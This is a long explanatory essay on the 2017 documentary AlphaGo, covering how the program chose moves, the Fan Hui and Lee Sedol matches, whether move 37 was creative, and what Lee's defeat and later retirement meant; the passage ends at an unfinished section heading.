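# AlphaGo (2017): Greg Kohs's documentary of the Lee Sedol match

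## The film, the game of Go and the two matches

*AlphaGo* is a 90-minute documentary from 2017, directed and shot by the American filmmaker Greg Kohs. It is about a computer program of the same name that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London company that has been part of Google since 2014. The early scenes cover October 2015, when the program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in private. Most of the rest takes place in Seoul in March 2016, when the program beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

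Viewers and commentators have claimed that one of AlphaGo's moves in the Seoul match was creative, that Lee's defeat was a human loss that offered some consolation, that the result marked a leap in artificial intelligence (AI), and that it shocked China into a national effort. Judging any of these claims requires some knowledge of Go, the program and what Kohs chose to show.

### Go and the trouble it gave computers

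Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who surrounds an opponent's stone captures it and takes it off the board. Players score by surrounding territory, and the higher score wins. White gets extra points for moving second (7.5 in Seoul). Strong players are ranked in dan, and professional ranks run from 1 to 9 dan. Fan was 2 dan and Lee was 9 dan.

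A chess player has about 20 possible moves in a typical position and a Go player about 200. These figures come from the film, as transcribed by machine in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*. Looking ten moves ahead therefore means considering about 10^13 sequences in chess and about 10^23 in Go, ten billion times as many. Go has around 10^170 possible board positions, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, so no computer can work through them all.

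A program that cannot read to the end of the game has to stop somewhere and judge who is ahead, and in Go that judgement is hard to write down as rules. Strong players often say only that a move felt right. In *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, the British Go Association's president, Diamond (2016), quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 that the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess".

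Diamond's history of Go programs supports this. The first one, from about 1968, could barely beat a beginner. Progress quickened after 2006, when researchers began to judge positions by having the computer play many continuations to the end and count the wins. In March 2012 a program called Zen beat a top professional, Takemiya Masaki, with a head start of four stones. But in October 2015, the month of Fan's match, Zen played Germany's leading amateur without a head start and lost 3–1.

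### How AlphaGo chooses a move

Silver and Hassabis (2016), two of the program's makers, described its three-part design in *AlphaGo*, a post on Google's research blog. Demis Hassabis is DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, and David Silver was one of its researchers.

The policy network gives each possible move a probability. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable connections. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves from human games, played mostly by strong amateurs on an internet server. The engineers adjusted the connections until the network could predict the human player's move 57% of the time, up from the previous record of 44%.

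Imitation alone does not produce a player better than the people imitated, so the second stage was self-play. The program played thousands of games against versions of itself and learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Moves from games it won became more probable, and moves from games it lost became less so. The resulting policy network could beat the best existing Go programs without looking ahead.

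The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained it on games AlphaGo played against itself, using the winner of each game as the right answer.

During a game, AlphaGo uses both networks in a tree search. Starting from the current position, the program considers a few moves that the policy network rates as likely, then a few likely replies to each, and so on, building a tree of variations. It scores each new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated play-out to the end of the game. It then uses that score to update its estimate for every move on the path that led there. Later passes explore the branches that have scored well more often. When the search ends, the program plays the move that has done best. The policy network limits how many moves the program considers at each position, and the value network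 limits how far ahead it searches. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo.

AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin, which explains much of what puzzles people in the film. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. The moves that human experts called lazy or took for errors often resulted from this preference. In a scene during game two, the DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel visits the commentators and explains the preference and the program's three parts.

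By late 2015 DeepMind had good reason to look for human opponents. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, had won all but one of 500 games against the other leading Go programs.

### London, October 2015

Fan played at DeepMind's offices from 5 to 9 October. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published its paper on the program. The program won 5–0, and DeepMind presented this as the first time a program had beaten a professional. That is true only of games on the full board with no head start. Programs had already beaten professionals who gave them extra stones, and in 2010 one had won a level game against a professional on a small 9-by-9 board.

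The film leaves out half of the games that Fan and the program played that week. Toby Manning, the British Go Association's treasurer, was the independent referee. His report, in Diamond's insert, describes two separate matches of five games each. In the morning games each player had an hour, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. The afternoon games used only the 30-second periods. Only the morning games count towards the 5–0. Course notes from the University of Alberta give the score of the informal afternoon games as 3–2 to AlphaGo, so Fan won two of the ten. In the film Fan recounts losing every game, and nothing on screen corrects this.

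The omission is defensible because the morning games were the formal match, but it makes the program look more dominant than it was. The score alone has the same effect. By Manning's account, AlphaGo won the first game by only 1.5 points (2.5 in other records), and Fan could probably have won the third with one sensible move before he made what Manning calls a catastrophic error. Fan thought at the time that he would do better with longer time limits. His two wins came in the faster games, but five quick games are too few to support a conclusion.

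Manning had also played the program beforehand, lost by about 17 points, and was still not convinced that it was of professional strength. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the games, doubted that it was ready for the world's best. Given these doubts, Lee Sedol's confidence before Seoul looks less like arrogance. He was judging the program by its games against Fan, and DeepMind had five more months to train it.

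### Seoul, March 2016

The match with Lee took place at the Four Seasons Hotel. Each player had two hours, then three periods of 60 seconds. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and a strong amateur, sat opposite Lee and placed the program's stones. The prize was a million dollars, which DeepMind said it would give to charities and Go organisations. The losing side resigned in all five games.

| Game | Date | Black | White | Winner | Moves |
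|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | Lee | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 280 |

Game three decided the match, but games two and four are the famous ones. Game two contained move 37, an unexpected move by AlphaGo on the fifth line. Game four contained move 78, a wedge by Lee, after which the program misread the position and lost. The rules called for a random draw of colours in game five, but Lee, who had just won with White, asked to play Black because a win with Black would be worth more. Hassabis agreed.

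### How Kohs builds the story

Kohs tells events in order and devotes the first part of the film to Fan. Hassabis emails to invite him to London to see a Go project, and Fan imagines that the researchers may want to wire him up and scan his brain. He loses and goes for a walk alone. (Manning's report also mentions a walk, after the third game.) When the result becomes public, people online dismiss him as not a real professional. DeepMind then asks him back as an adviser. He spends his days playing the program and finds a serious weakness in it. By the time the film reaches Seoul, he is working for DeepMind and is the only person who has been in Lee's position. Much of what a viewer learns about Lee's state of mind comes from Fan.

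His discovery gives the DeepMind team a story of its own. The program handles some areas of the game badly, and when it strays into one it may treat a dead group of stones as alive. The engineers call these episodes delusions. They run out of time to fix them, freeze the code and fly to Korea thinking they might be humiliated. In *AlphaGo*, a review for Eye for Film, Kermode observed that the program therefore enters the match as the underdog.

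In Seoul the film moves between the playing room, the commentary rooms and a control room where the engineers watch the program's estimate of its chances, which neither Lee nor the commentators can see. Viewers need the commentators because few of them can read a Go board. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, and his co-host Chris Garlock provide reactions in English, and Korean broadcasters provide others. Kohs uses the estimate best in game five. It is high, but the engineers suspect another delusion, and none of them plays well enough to check. They spend the game dreading a collapse, and learn that the program really is winning when they hear that the Korean commentators have called the game for it.

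The film focuses on games two and four. Crosbie, in *The Strange Beauty of 'AlphaGo'*, a report for Inverse from the premiere, observed that it centers on moves 37 and 78. The filmmakers chose to give each side one astonishing move, a balance that the 4–1 result would not suggest. Someone interested only in who won the match would have emphasized games one and three.

### Access, production and release

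DeepMind asked for the film. Gary Krieg, one of the producers, was then working at Google Creative Lab, and he recalled in Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday* that Hassabis asked whether the lab could send a camera crew to Seoul. Krieg knew Kohs from commercials, and Kohs had worked for the lab before. The two decided to film in London too, in the weeks beforehand, to catch the moment when the engineers locked the code. Krieg said they could see by the second day in Seoul that they had a feature film. Kohs has given a later moment. Crosbie reports that at the premiere Kohs said of Lee's win in game four, "That's when I knew I really had a film".

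According to Krieg's timeline, the crew arrived months after Fan's defeat. The scenes of October 2015 presumably use footage that DeepMind had shot for itself (a speaker in the film mentions an agreement to film the match) and interviews recorded afterwards.

Kohs had spent ten years at NFL Films, which makes films about American football, and knew nothing about Go. He told the film organisation Jackson Wild that his ignorance had helped because it let him approach the games and interviews with curiosity. Krieg remembers Hassabis, the film's main subject, advising early on that they concentrate on why the researchers were doing the work, not how. The finished film follows that advice closely.

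Moxie Pictures' *AlphaGo* page credits Krieg, Josh Rosen and Kevin Proudfoot as producers and Dan Levinson and Robert Fernandez as executive producers. Moxie produced the film with Reel As Dirt. Cindy Lee edited it, and Volker Bertelmann, who performs as Hauschka, wrote the music. The film premiered at the Tribeca Film Festival in New York on 21 April 2017, the date Google lists as its release. It opened in New York cinemas on 29 September and in Los Angeles the next month. Netflix distributed it, and it later became free to watch on YouTube.

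Kohs and Krieg kept filming at DeepMind and made *The Thinking Game*, a portrait of Hassabis that follows the company's work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. The film premiered at Tribeca in June 2024, and Google released it for free on YouTube in November 2025. According to the Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, the film had close to 300 million views by January 2026, and Google funded it and kept the copyright.

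### Audience figures

Audience figures for the Seoul match vary, and they count different things. The lowest come from the English-language commentary at the start of game two, which Kohs includes in the film. It estimates that game one had 60 million viewers in China and perhaps 80 million worldwide. Crosbie repeats the 60 million but applies it to "the matches". Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page claims an audience of more than 200 million worldwide for the five games, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ancient Chinese board game treated with NFL-like drama and intrigue* also gives an estimate of 200 million. The highest figure, over 280 million, is on ROCO Films' *AlphaGo* page, a distributor's advertisement for the film.

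None of these sources explains its method. The figures for one game and for five do not contradict each other, but no source says whether a person who watched all five games counts once or five times. The 200 million figure at least comes from the match's organiser. The 280 million figure has no stated basis, so it is safest not to use it.

### Reception

Reviewers liked the film. It has 100% approval on Rotten Tomatoes, though from only ten reviews. The Los Angeles Times reviewer found it lively and compelling, and recognised in it the methods of NFL Films, which give as much room to the drama off the field as to the drama on it. Kermode gave it four stars and also called it a kind of sports movie. She thought the technical explanations were sufficient for the story, but warned that the film was not for anyone who wanted to know in detail how such a program works. Film Threat also gave it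 four stars, and praised Kohs for showing players whose spirit the program had strengthened. The film won an audience award in Warsaw and prizes at the Denver and Traverse City festivals.

The complaints concern what the film leaves out. In Sloan Science & Film's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a writer for the Museum of the Moving Image in New York remarked that the film seems more about people than research, yet Kohs makes little attempt to leave "the confines of conference rooms". This is a little unfair if taken literally, because Kohs goes to Bordeaux with Fan and to the school in Korea where Lee trained as a boy. But the film hardly leaves the hotel once the match begins, and the writer was right that the ethics of AI get only a passing mention. The writer also found it amazing that Kohs was in the room at all.

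The Georgia Straight's *VIFF 2017* (2017), a review from the Vancouver festival, was harsher. It recommended the film as an account of the match but called it a superficial inquiry into AI, too much in awe of the technology. Its example was Kasparov's remark, repeated approvingly in the film, that a good human plus a machine is the best combination. The reviewer asked why nobody had considered who built the machine.

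## Move 37 and whether a machine can be creative

Early in game two, while Lee was away from the table smoking, Huang placed the black stone for AlphaGo's move 37. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players often use shoulder hits against stones on the third line. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth, which professionals had long considered a bad exchange because it gives the opponent too much territory underneath.

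The film shows people's reactions to the move before explaining it. One commentator thinks it is a mistake, and another cannot tell whether it is good or bad. Fan says a human would never play it because it is "just bad", though he can't say why. Lee comes back and thinks for more than 12 minutes, where Fan would expect one or two. As Fan keeps looking, he changes his mind and starts to see the stone as a link that makes all of Black's earlier stones work together.

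Kohs includes Lee's verdict in this scene, though Lee must have given it in an interview after the game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page has the clearest English wording. Lee had thought the program was a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He also said AlphaGo had shown that moves people thought creative "were actually conventional", a remark Halina (2021) quotes from the film in *Insightful artificial intelligence*.

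### What "1 in 10,000" means

A DeepMind researcher says in the film that he looked inside the program and found that it gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human would play move 37. This figure is an estimate of human behaviour because it comes from the policy network, and AlphaGo's tree search used the version of that network trained only to imitate people. That version worked better in the search than the one improved by self-play. In their *Nature* paper on the program, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) guess that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play favours a single best one.

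However, the network learned from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, between players the server ranked at 6 to 9 dan. Most were strong amateurs, not Lee's peers. (Halina calls them professionals, but the *Nature* paper does not.) In more than a third of the games, one side had a head start. The figure therefore estimates how often a strong KGS player would choose the move in that position, and nobody measured how often a top professional would.

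Later retellings word the claim more loosely. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan refers to the chance of "a player" selecting the move and adds that no experienced human would ever have played it. Google DeepMind's page gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which is wrong because the move was the program's first choice by the end of the search.

### How the search overruled the network

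If the policy network rated the move so low, why did AlphaGo play it? The network's probability, called the prior, only decides where the search looks first. On each pass through the tree, the program picks the move with the highest score, and the *Nature* paper gives the rule:

score = estimated value + c × prior × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to that move)

The estimated value runs from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win) and averages all the results the search has found below that move. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploration. Total visits are the search's passes through the current position, and c is a constant, set to 5 for the match against Fan. A move's bonus is larger if its prior is high, and shrinks with each visit to the move.

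Suppose, using invented numbers, that the search has visited a position 100,000 times. The favourite move, with a prior of 0.3, has received 60,000 of those visits, and another move, with a prior of 0.0001, has received none. Suppose also that the program gives an untried move a value of 0, meaning an even game.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Estimated value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
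| Favourite | 0.3 | 60,000 | 0.150 | 0.008 | 0.158 (just under) |
| Untried | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.158 (just over) |

The untried move now has a slightly higher score than the favourite, so the search tries it on the next pass. If the result is poor, say −0.2, the move's score falls to about −0.12 and the search doesn't return to it for a long time. If the result is 0.3, its score rises to about 0.38 and it gets the next pass too. The bonus soon shrinks to almost nothing, but the search keeps returning to the move as long as its average result stays above the favourite's.

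When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few lucky results can distort an average. A good move found late in the search would have to overtake those 60,000 visits, so the match version searched for longer whenever the most-visited move and the highest-valued move differed. The example also leaves out a step in which the program narrows the gap between the priors of likely and unlikely moves.

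In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey infers that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its prior. Bailey also points out that the search contains some randomness, so the same program might not have played the move every time in the same position.

The researcher in the film says that AlphaGo "knew" the move was unlikely and went beyond its human guide. It's fair to say that the search went beyond the guide, but saying that the program "knew" the move was unlikely could mislead, because it suggests that the program was trying to be original. The rule doesn't reward a move for being rare. The low prior counted against move 37, and the program chose it anyway because the results below it were good.

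Fan's account in Google Arts & Culture makes the opposite mistake, saying that human tradition did not encumber the program's decisions. That fits later versions, which learned without human games, but in Seoul the program's search used a model of human play. The 1 in 10,000 figure came from that model.

### Move 78 and AlphaGo's collapse

Lee, playing White, was losing game four, and Black had a large area in the centre that looked like solid territory. Lee spent seven or eight minutes on one move, then wedged a white stone between two black ones. The Chinese professional Gu Li called it a divine move. Redmond, in the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016), called it brilliant and said it enabled Lee to win.

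AlphaGo's reply was the losing mistake. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported Hassabis's tweet that the program went wrong at move 79. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances stayed favourable for several more moves. The engineers in the control room then watch it fall more sharply than they have seen before. The program is searching 95 moves ahead instead of the usual 50 or 60. AlphaGo begins to play moves so poor that a commentator wonders whether Huang has clicked on the wrong point, and Lee looks confused.

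Afterwards the team looks up the probability that the policy network had given the wedge, which was 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000. Someone in the room rounds this and describes it as a belief that only one in ten thousand humans would have found the move. This is a mistake, because the network estimates what a strong KGS player would play, not what people in general would play, and "found" assumes that the move was correct. The same conversation contains good evidence that such figures are a poor guide to the best professionals. Someone recalls Lee saying that the wedge was the only move he considered.

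AlphaGo's selection rule partly explains its mistake. A move with a prior of 0.00007 gets very few visits, so AlphaGo had hardly explored the wedge before Lee played it, as a strong British amateur pointed out soon after the game (Uberdude, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a thread on a Go forum). This explains why the program was unprepared, but not why it still chose a bad reply once it could spend all its thinking time on the position. Its estimates of the positions that followed must have been wrong.

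Fan had found a weakness of this general kind before the match, and the team had flown to Seoul without fully fixing it. The film encourages viewers to connect his discovery with Lee's win, which is plausible, but no one in the film shows that the two faults were the same. Silver was more careful in his statement after the game, printed by beSUCCESS. He said that because AlphaGo learned from self-play, it was hard to say where the holes in its knowledge would be, and a strong player might push it into one.

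Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look for a bug, but they found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, who was on the team, told IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) that the bug was Lee's "ingenuous move", presumably meaning "ingenious". The remark is gracious, and true in the sense that the code ran as written, but it slightly understates AlphaGo's failure, since AlphaGo missed a correct reply that was available.

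On the day, professionals on the American Go Association's broadcast could not make the wedge work if Black answered correctly, according to Apetresc and Uberdude (2016) in the same forum thread. Two years later, Uberdude (2018), in *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero*, reached the same conclusion and named the right reply, a threat to capture the wedging stone from below. Leela Zero, a next-generation open-source program, was not much help in finding that reply. When another forum member had it play both sides, its first replies to the wedge matched AlphaGo's. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo, a stronger successor, keeps a comfortable lead after move 78.

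Move 37 has held up better than Lee's famous move. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one small exchange first and then played the same move. Move 37 was therefore probably sound, while Lee's move probably was not. Lee's was still a reasonable choice, because he was behind against an opponent that rarely erred, ordinary moves would have lost, and he found a problem that AlphaGo could not solve.

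### Slack moves

Most of the moves that puzzled the commentators were of a third type, "slack" moves, which look lazy because a bigger gain is available elsewhere. AlphaGo plays them because it chooses moves by the chance of winning rather than the margin. A commentator in the film says human players had been using the score as a stand-in for the chance of winning, when a single point is enough to win. He expects such lessons to influence Go for the next thousand years.

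The same preference helps to explain AlphaGo's poor moves at the end of game four. A losing human may try to reduce the margin, but a narrow loss was worth no more to AlphaGo than a heavy one, so when every good move seemed to lose, it had no reason to avoid a hopeless gamble. Spectators therefore had trouble telling whether an odd move meant that the program was safely ahead or losing. In game five an early move looked like an error, and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, said only that it "could have been a creative and effective new move".

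### What counts as creative

In Google Arts & Culture, Hassabis proposes a test close to "creative and effective". He argues that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, so a move is truly creative only if it also works. The estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing move 37 therefore doesn't establish that the move was creative. Early in a game, a player has some 300 legal moves, and a network that predicts human play will give most of them almost no chance, in nearly every case because they are bad.

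Margaret Boden, who worked on creativity and computing, defined a creative idea or artefact as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and philosophers often use her definition. She also distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing way of thinking, such as a new melody in an established style. Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking itself, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before.

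The case for move 37 then runs as follows:

1. A product is creative if it is new, surprising and valuable.
2. Move 37 was new, because professionals did not play such shoulder hits in such positions.
3. It surprised experts.
4. It was a good move.
5. The idea came from the program's search. AlphaGo did not copy it from a human game, and no one at DeepMind supplied it.
6. So move 37 was creative, and AlphaGo was its source.

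Surprise is the easiest of these criteria to grant. The claim that the move was new rests on what professionals said at the time, which is good evidence but not a search of old game records. To show that the move was valuable, people usually cite the result of the game, and Hassabis goes further and says the move proved decisive. That is hard to establish from one game, especially as Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead in it. KataGo's agreement is better evidence of the move's value.

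The fifth premise fits poorly with an earlier scene. After game one, a team member says that everything AlphaGo does comes from humans, who made its data and algorithms, and that its win is really a human achievement. After move 37, the film credits the machine. Both can be true, since people built the process that found the move, but in that case the move was not DeepMind's idea, just as a pupil's discovery is not the teacher's.

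Taken alone, move 37 looks like exploratory creativity, since it obeys the rules of Go and serves the ordinary aim of winning. Halina argues that AlphaGo's play as a whole was transformational. Her examples include its habit of leaving a standard corner sequence before professionals thought it was finished, and a "giant crawl" along the second line, which a proverb calls the route to defeat. Her argument depends on what counts as the way of thinking being transformed. If it is the rules of Go, AlphaGo changed nothing. Boden meant a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values, and on that reading AlphaGo did change how players think about Go, though move 37 could not have done so by itself.

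### Objections

The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Beyond the AI paradox* raises the most common doubt, that move 37 was perhaps simply an unexpected move from an algorithm designed to maximise its chances of winning. AlphaGo had no intentions or understanding. The philosopher Matravers, in *There's no such thing as AI art*, holds that a painting without intention isn't art, because art connects us with someone who meant something by each decision and had something at stake. That may well be right about paintings, but it applies poorly to Go, where a move is just as strong whatever the player meant by it.

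Halina takes the question of understanding more seriously than most defenders of AlphaGo, and she borrows her standards from research on animals. When some ravens first see food hanging on a long string, they pull up a loop, stand on it and pull again until they reach the food. Researchers who credit the birds with insight look for the ability to think through a course of action before trying it and the ability to apply general knowledge of how things work to new situations.

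In her view, AlphaGo has something like the first, because its search tries out moves and rejects them before it commits to one. It lacks the second. Tibetan Go awards extra points for holding all four corners, and a human player can adjust to that in a minute, but AlphaGo was trained only for standard Go and can't play the variant successfully. Halina concludes that AlphaGo produces creative results by a process unlike animal insight. She adds that its lack of human concepts may even help, since a player who has repeated a proverb for years finds it hard to see past it. That last point needs qualifying for the version that played in Seoul, because its policy network had absorbed many human habits and it relied on search to get past them.

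The Harvard philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly raises a different objection in MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019). He grants that AlphaGo is creative "in some important sense", but he calls Go a "toy domain", where a strategy is good if and only if it wins, and no player can change that. He argues that the deepest human creativity changes what people count as good. His example is the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who conducted a 1913 concert in Vienna that ended in a riot, and whose own music changed what people understand music to be. Kelly thinks AlphaGo could never do the equivalent, because its goal was fixed before it played a move.

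This is the strongest of the objections, but it proves less than the essay's title suggests. By the same standard, no Go player has ever been creative in the deepest sense, and neither has a mathematician who finds a brilliant proof by familiar methods. Move 78 would fail the standard as well as move 37. Kelly could accept that, but his disagreement with Halina then looks smaller than it did at first. Both allow that AlphaGo did something creative within Go, and they differ over how much that is worth.

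Kelly also holds that an idea counts as creative only if some community eventually accepts it. Fan and Lee, not AlphaGo, judged the move beautiful and important. Yet Schoenberg needed other people's acceptance too, so the requirement does not by itself separate humans from machines. Kelly answers that listeners could hear in Schoenberg's music a vision of how the world should be, and that no one can honestly hear one in an algorithm's output. This argument is persuasive for music. In Go, however, the program had rated move 37 highly before any human approved of it, and the later evidence that the move was sound doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

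Move 37 was creative by both Boden's definition and Hassabis's. AlphaGo had no purposes of its own and no understanding beyond Go, so whether it was a creative agent, as Lee's words imply, depends on whether creativity requires either of these.

### "Move 37" as a catchphrase

Near the end of the film, one speaker hopes that people will look back on more moments in other fields as "just like Move 37". The phrase has since become shorthand for a machine's original idea. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) applies it to AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms by writing and testing code. He writes that AlphaEvolve had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which neural networks run.

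The comparison is a good one. As in Go, the goal was fixed in advance and a computer could check each attempt, so an idea that looked strange to people could still be shown to work. Kelly had drawn the same parallel less warmly in MIT Technology Review. He allowed that a machine that found a clever proof of a famous open problem might count as a creative mathematician, but said it would be "akin to AlphaGo", impressive and nothing like Schoenberg. Such a machine was hypothetical in 2019, but AI systems have since found proofs for famous open problems.

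Hassabis no longer treats move 37 as the height of machine creativity. He calls it a glimpse of what AI might do, but says that for true invention a machine would have to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it.

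## Human loss, and the consolation the film offers

AlphaGo's wins make almost everyone in the film unhappy, including some of the people who built the program, but for different reasons. Lee lost a match he had expected to win easily. Humans lost their place as the best players of Go. Professionals who had given their lives to the game had reason to wonder what that effort was now worth. Kohs moves between these losses without separating them, and the consolation he offers at the end addresses some better than others.

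### What people lost

Before the match, Lee predicts that he will win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1. After game three he apologises to the public, saying he has never felt so much pressure and wasn't good enough to overcome it. In Coconote's transcript, a DeepMind team member recalls that he couldn't celebrate the win because part of him "saw this man trying so hard" and being so disappointed. His sympathy is for Lee as an individual, and it would also make sense if a human had beaten him.

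Other scenes present Lee as a representative of humanity. He promises to do his best to protect humans, and Fan says Lee used to play for his country and himself but now plays for "the human". After game two, a reporter describes a heavy sadness over the whole floor of the hotel. Another journalist had stopped him to praise the technology, and then became melancholy too.

The mood reverses when Lee wins game four. People run into the street and chant, and a fellow player says he isn't usually happy when a colleague wins, but this felt like his own win. Lee thinks people cheered because they had felt helpless and afraid. He expects AI to be very hard to beat from then on, and says one win is enough. It showed that humans could still win a game, though the program was still the stronger player.

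It is harder to film the loss of what made Go worth devoting a life to, and most of the evidence for it comes from Fan. For him, Go is a mirror in which he sees himself. When he loses in London, he says, "I don't understand myself anymore." He later explains that a player can read a human opponent's feelings, but AlphaGo gives off none, so the player starts to doubt his own moves. Kohs also visits the school where Lee, aged eight, studied from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., seven days a week. One speaker says that Chinese, Japanese and Korean tradition ranked Go with music, poetry and painting as an accomplishment of educated people.

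Hassabis admits to feeling "a bit ambivalent" about winning, because he is a games player and considers Go the pinnacle of board games. He takes comfort in a Chinese professional's remark that if AlphaGo wins, people may start to see what the game is really about. The remark is generous, but it implies that the masters had not seen what the game is about. The Chinese champion Ke Jie drew that conclusion after a later version beat him in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes him as saying that computers had shown that humans were "completely wrong" about Go.

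### The consolation

Near the end of the film, a speaker who appears to be Cade Metz, then a reporter for Wired, presents the match as a gain. He says that "Move 37 begat Move 78" and that this gave Lee a new attitude. In his view Lee "improved through this machine", and he hopes the technology behind AlphaGo can do the same for everyone. Lee then says the match helped him find the reason he plays Go.

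The film's consolation depends on several claims, each of which needs its own evidence: AlphaGo's unexpected move led Lee to an unexpected move of his own, the experience made him a better player and renewed his love of the game, and similar machines can therefore help other people grow.

The link between the two moves is weak. They came in different games, three days apart, and the film introduces Lee as a player famous for creative fighting, so he did not need AlphaGo to teach him to play strange, aggressive moves. Fan thinks Lee had spent the earlier games trying things out to understand AlphaGo and had not played "his game", and a commentator describes the fight in game four as just the type Lee likes. On this account, Lee won by going back to his old style. The speaker does limit his claim to "a broad sense", and three defeats may have freed Lee to play as he liked, since others noticed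 that he seemed more relaxed. But that would be an effect of losing the match, not of move 37.

Fan is a better example than Lee of growth after defeat. After losing to AlphaGo, he came to find its moves beautiful, and by the end he says he sees the world differently. But as DeepMind's adviser he could play the program when no other professional could, so his experience shows that such growth is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

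### Véliz's warning

The film did not console the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who saw it in 2019. In *A Sad Victory*, an essay published that October on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, she wrote that she had read about the result in 2016 without feeling sad. The film astonished her because nearly everyone in it looked sad or troubled. The outcome "did not feel like a win for humanity" the way curing a disease or landing on the moon did. She allowed that the sadness might be sympathy for Lee, or nostalgia that people should get over. But it might also be a warning that technology is valuable only as a means of improving people's wellbeing, and that AlphaGo had not yet been shown to do so.

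The comparison with the moon landing is apt, since someone at DeepMind describes the company in the film as an Apollo programme for AI. It also suggests a simpler explanation of the sadness. DeepMind chose to demonstrate its program in a contest against a national hero, and a contest has a loser whatever the technology is worth, whereas curing a disease doesn't require anyone to lose in public. Véliz's reaction supports this explanation, because she felt little about the result until she saw Lee's face. Such sadness is poor evidence about whether a technology is good for people. Her principle doesn't depend on the sadness, though, and it is fair to ask whether AlphaGo made Go players' lives better.

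The only reader who commented below the essay objected that technology can be valuable because it adds to knowledge, and that AlphaGo was a toy application of deep learning, which could do a great deal for wellbeing elsewhere. The reader also saw no reason to be sad, arguing that playing Go requires understanding and emotions, so AlphaGo had not really played Go or beaten Lee.

AlphaFold has since supported the point about deep learning, but a benefit to biology does not address a Go player's loss. The claim that AlphaGo was not playing Go is the least convincing. Even if "playing" is the wrong word, the program found better moves than the professionals did, which is what troubled them.

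### Why Lee retired

Lee retired in 2019, two years after the film came out. He explained why in an interview with South Korea's Financial News, *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력* (연, 2026), where he joked that he was the first person to lose his job to AI. He had assumed that he would inspire others by advancing the technique of Go and showing them a path. Once players had to understand and follow AI, he no longer saw how he could do that, and being a professional lost its meaning. He had learned Go as an art, and he thinks art should have no correct answers, but players now study with what is in effect an answer sheet.

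Lee's own account of why he stopped playing is strong evidence against the film's happy ending. In the film, he has found his reason for playing. Less than four years after the match he had stopped, and he said AI was a large part of why. He was looking back after seven years, and people simplify their motives over time, but he describes the loss that the film's consolation was meant to address.

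Lee told an interviewer that he would "of course" play AlphaGo again and that it was an honour to be the first. He said he only wished he had known more about AI and prepared better. Since retiring he has written books, designed board games and taught at a university, and he says he is still looking for his main occupation.

Lee was more cheerful in an earlier statement, *8 years later* (Lee, 2024). He wrote that Go had become even more popular in Korea after the match, that students could learn far more by studying games played by AI, and that he was quite optimistic about AI if people set clear principles for it. He was writing for Google's own blog around the 20th anniversary of Google Korea, an occasion that didn't invite complaint. Still, the two statements are compatible, because an answer sheet can help students and also take away the purpose of a player who hoped to discover the answers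 himself.

### Did professionals get better?

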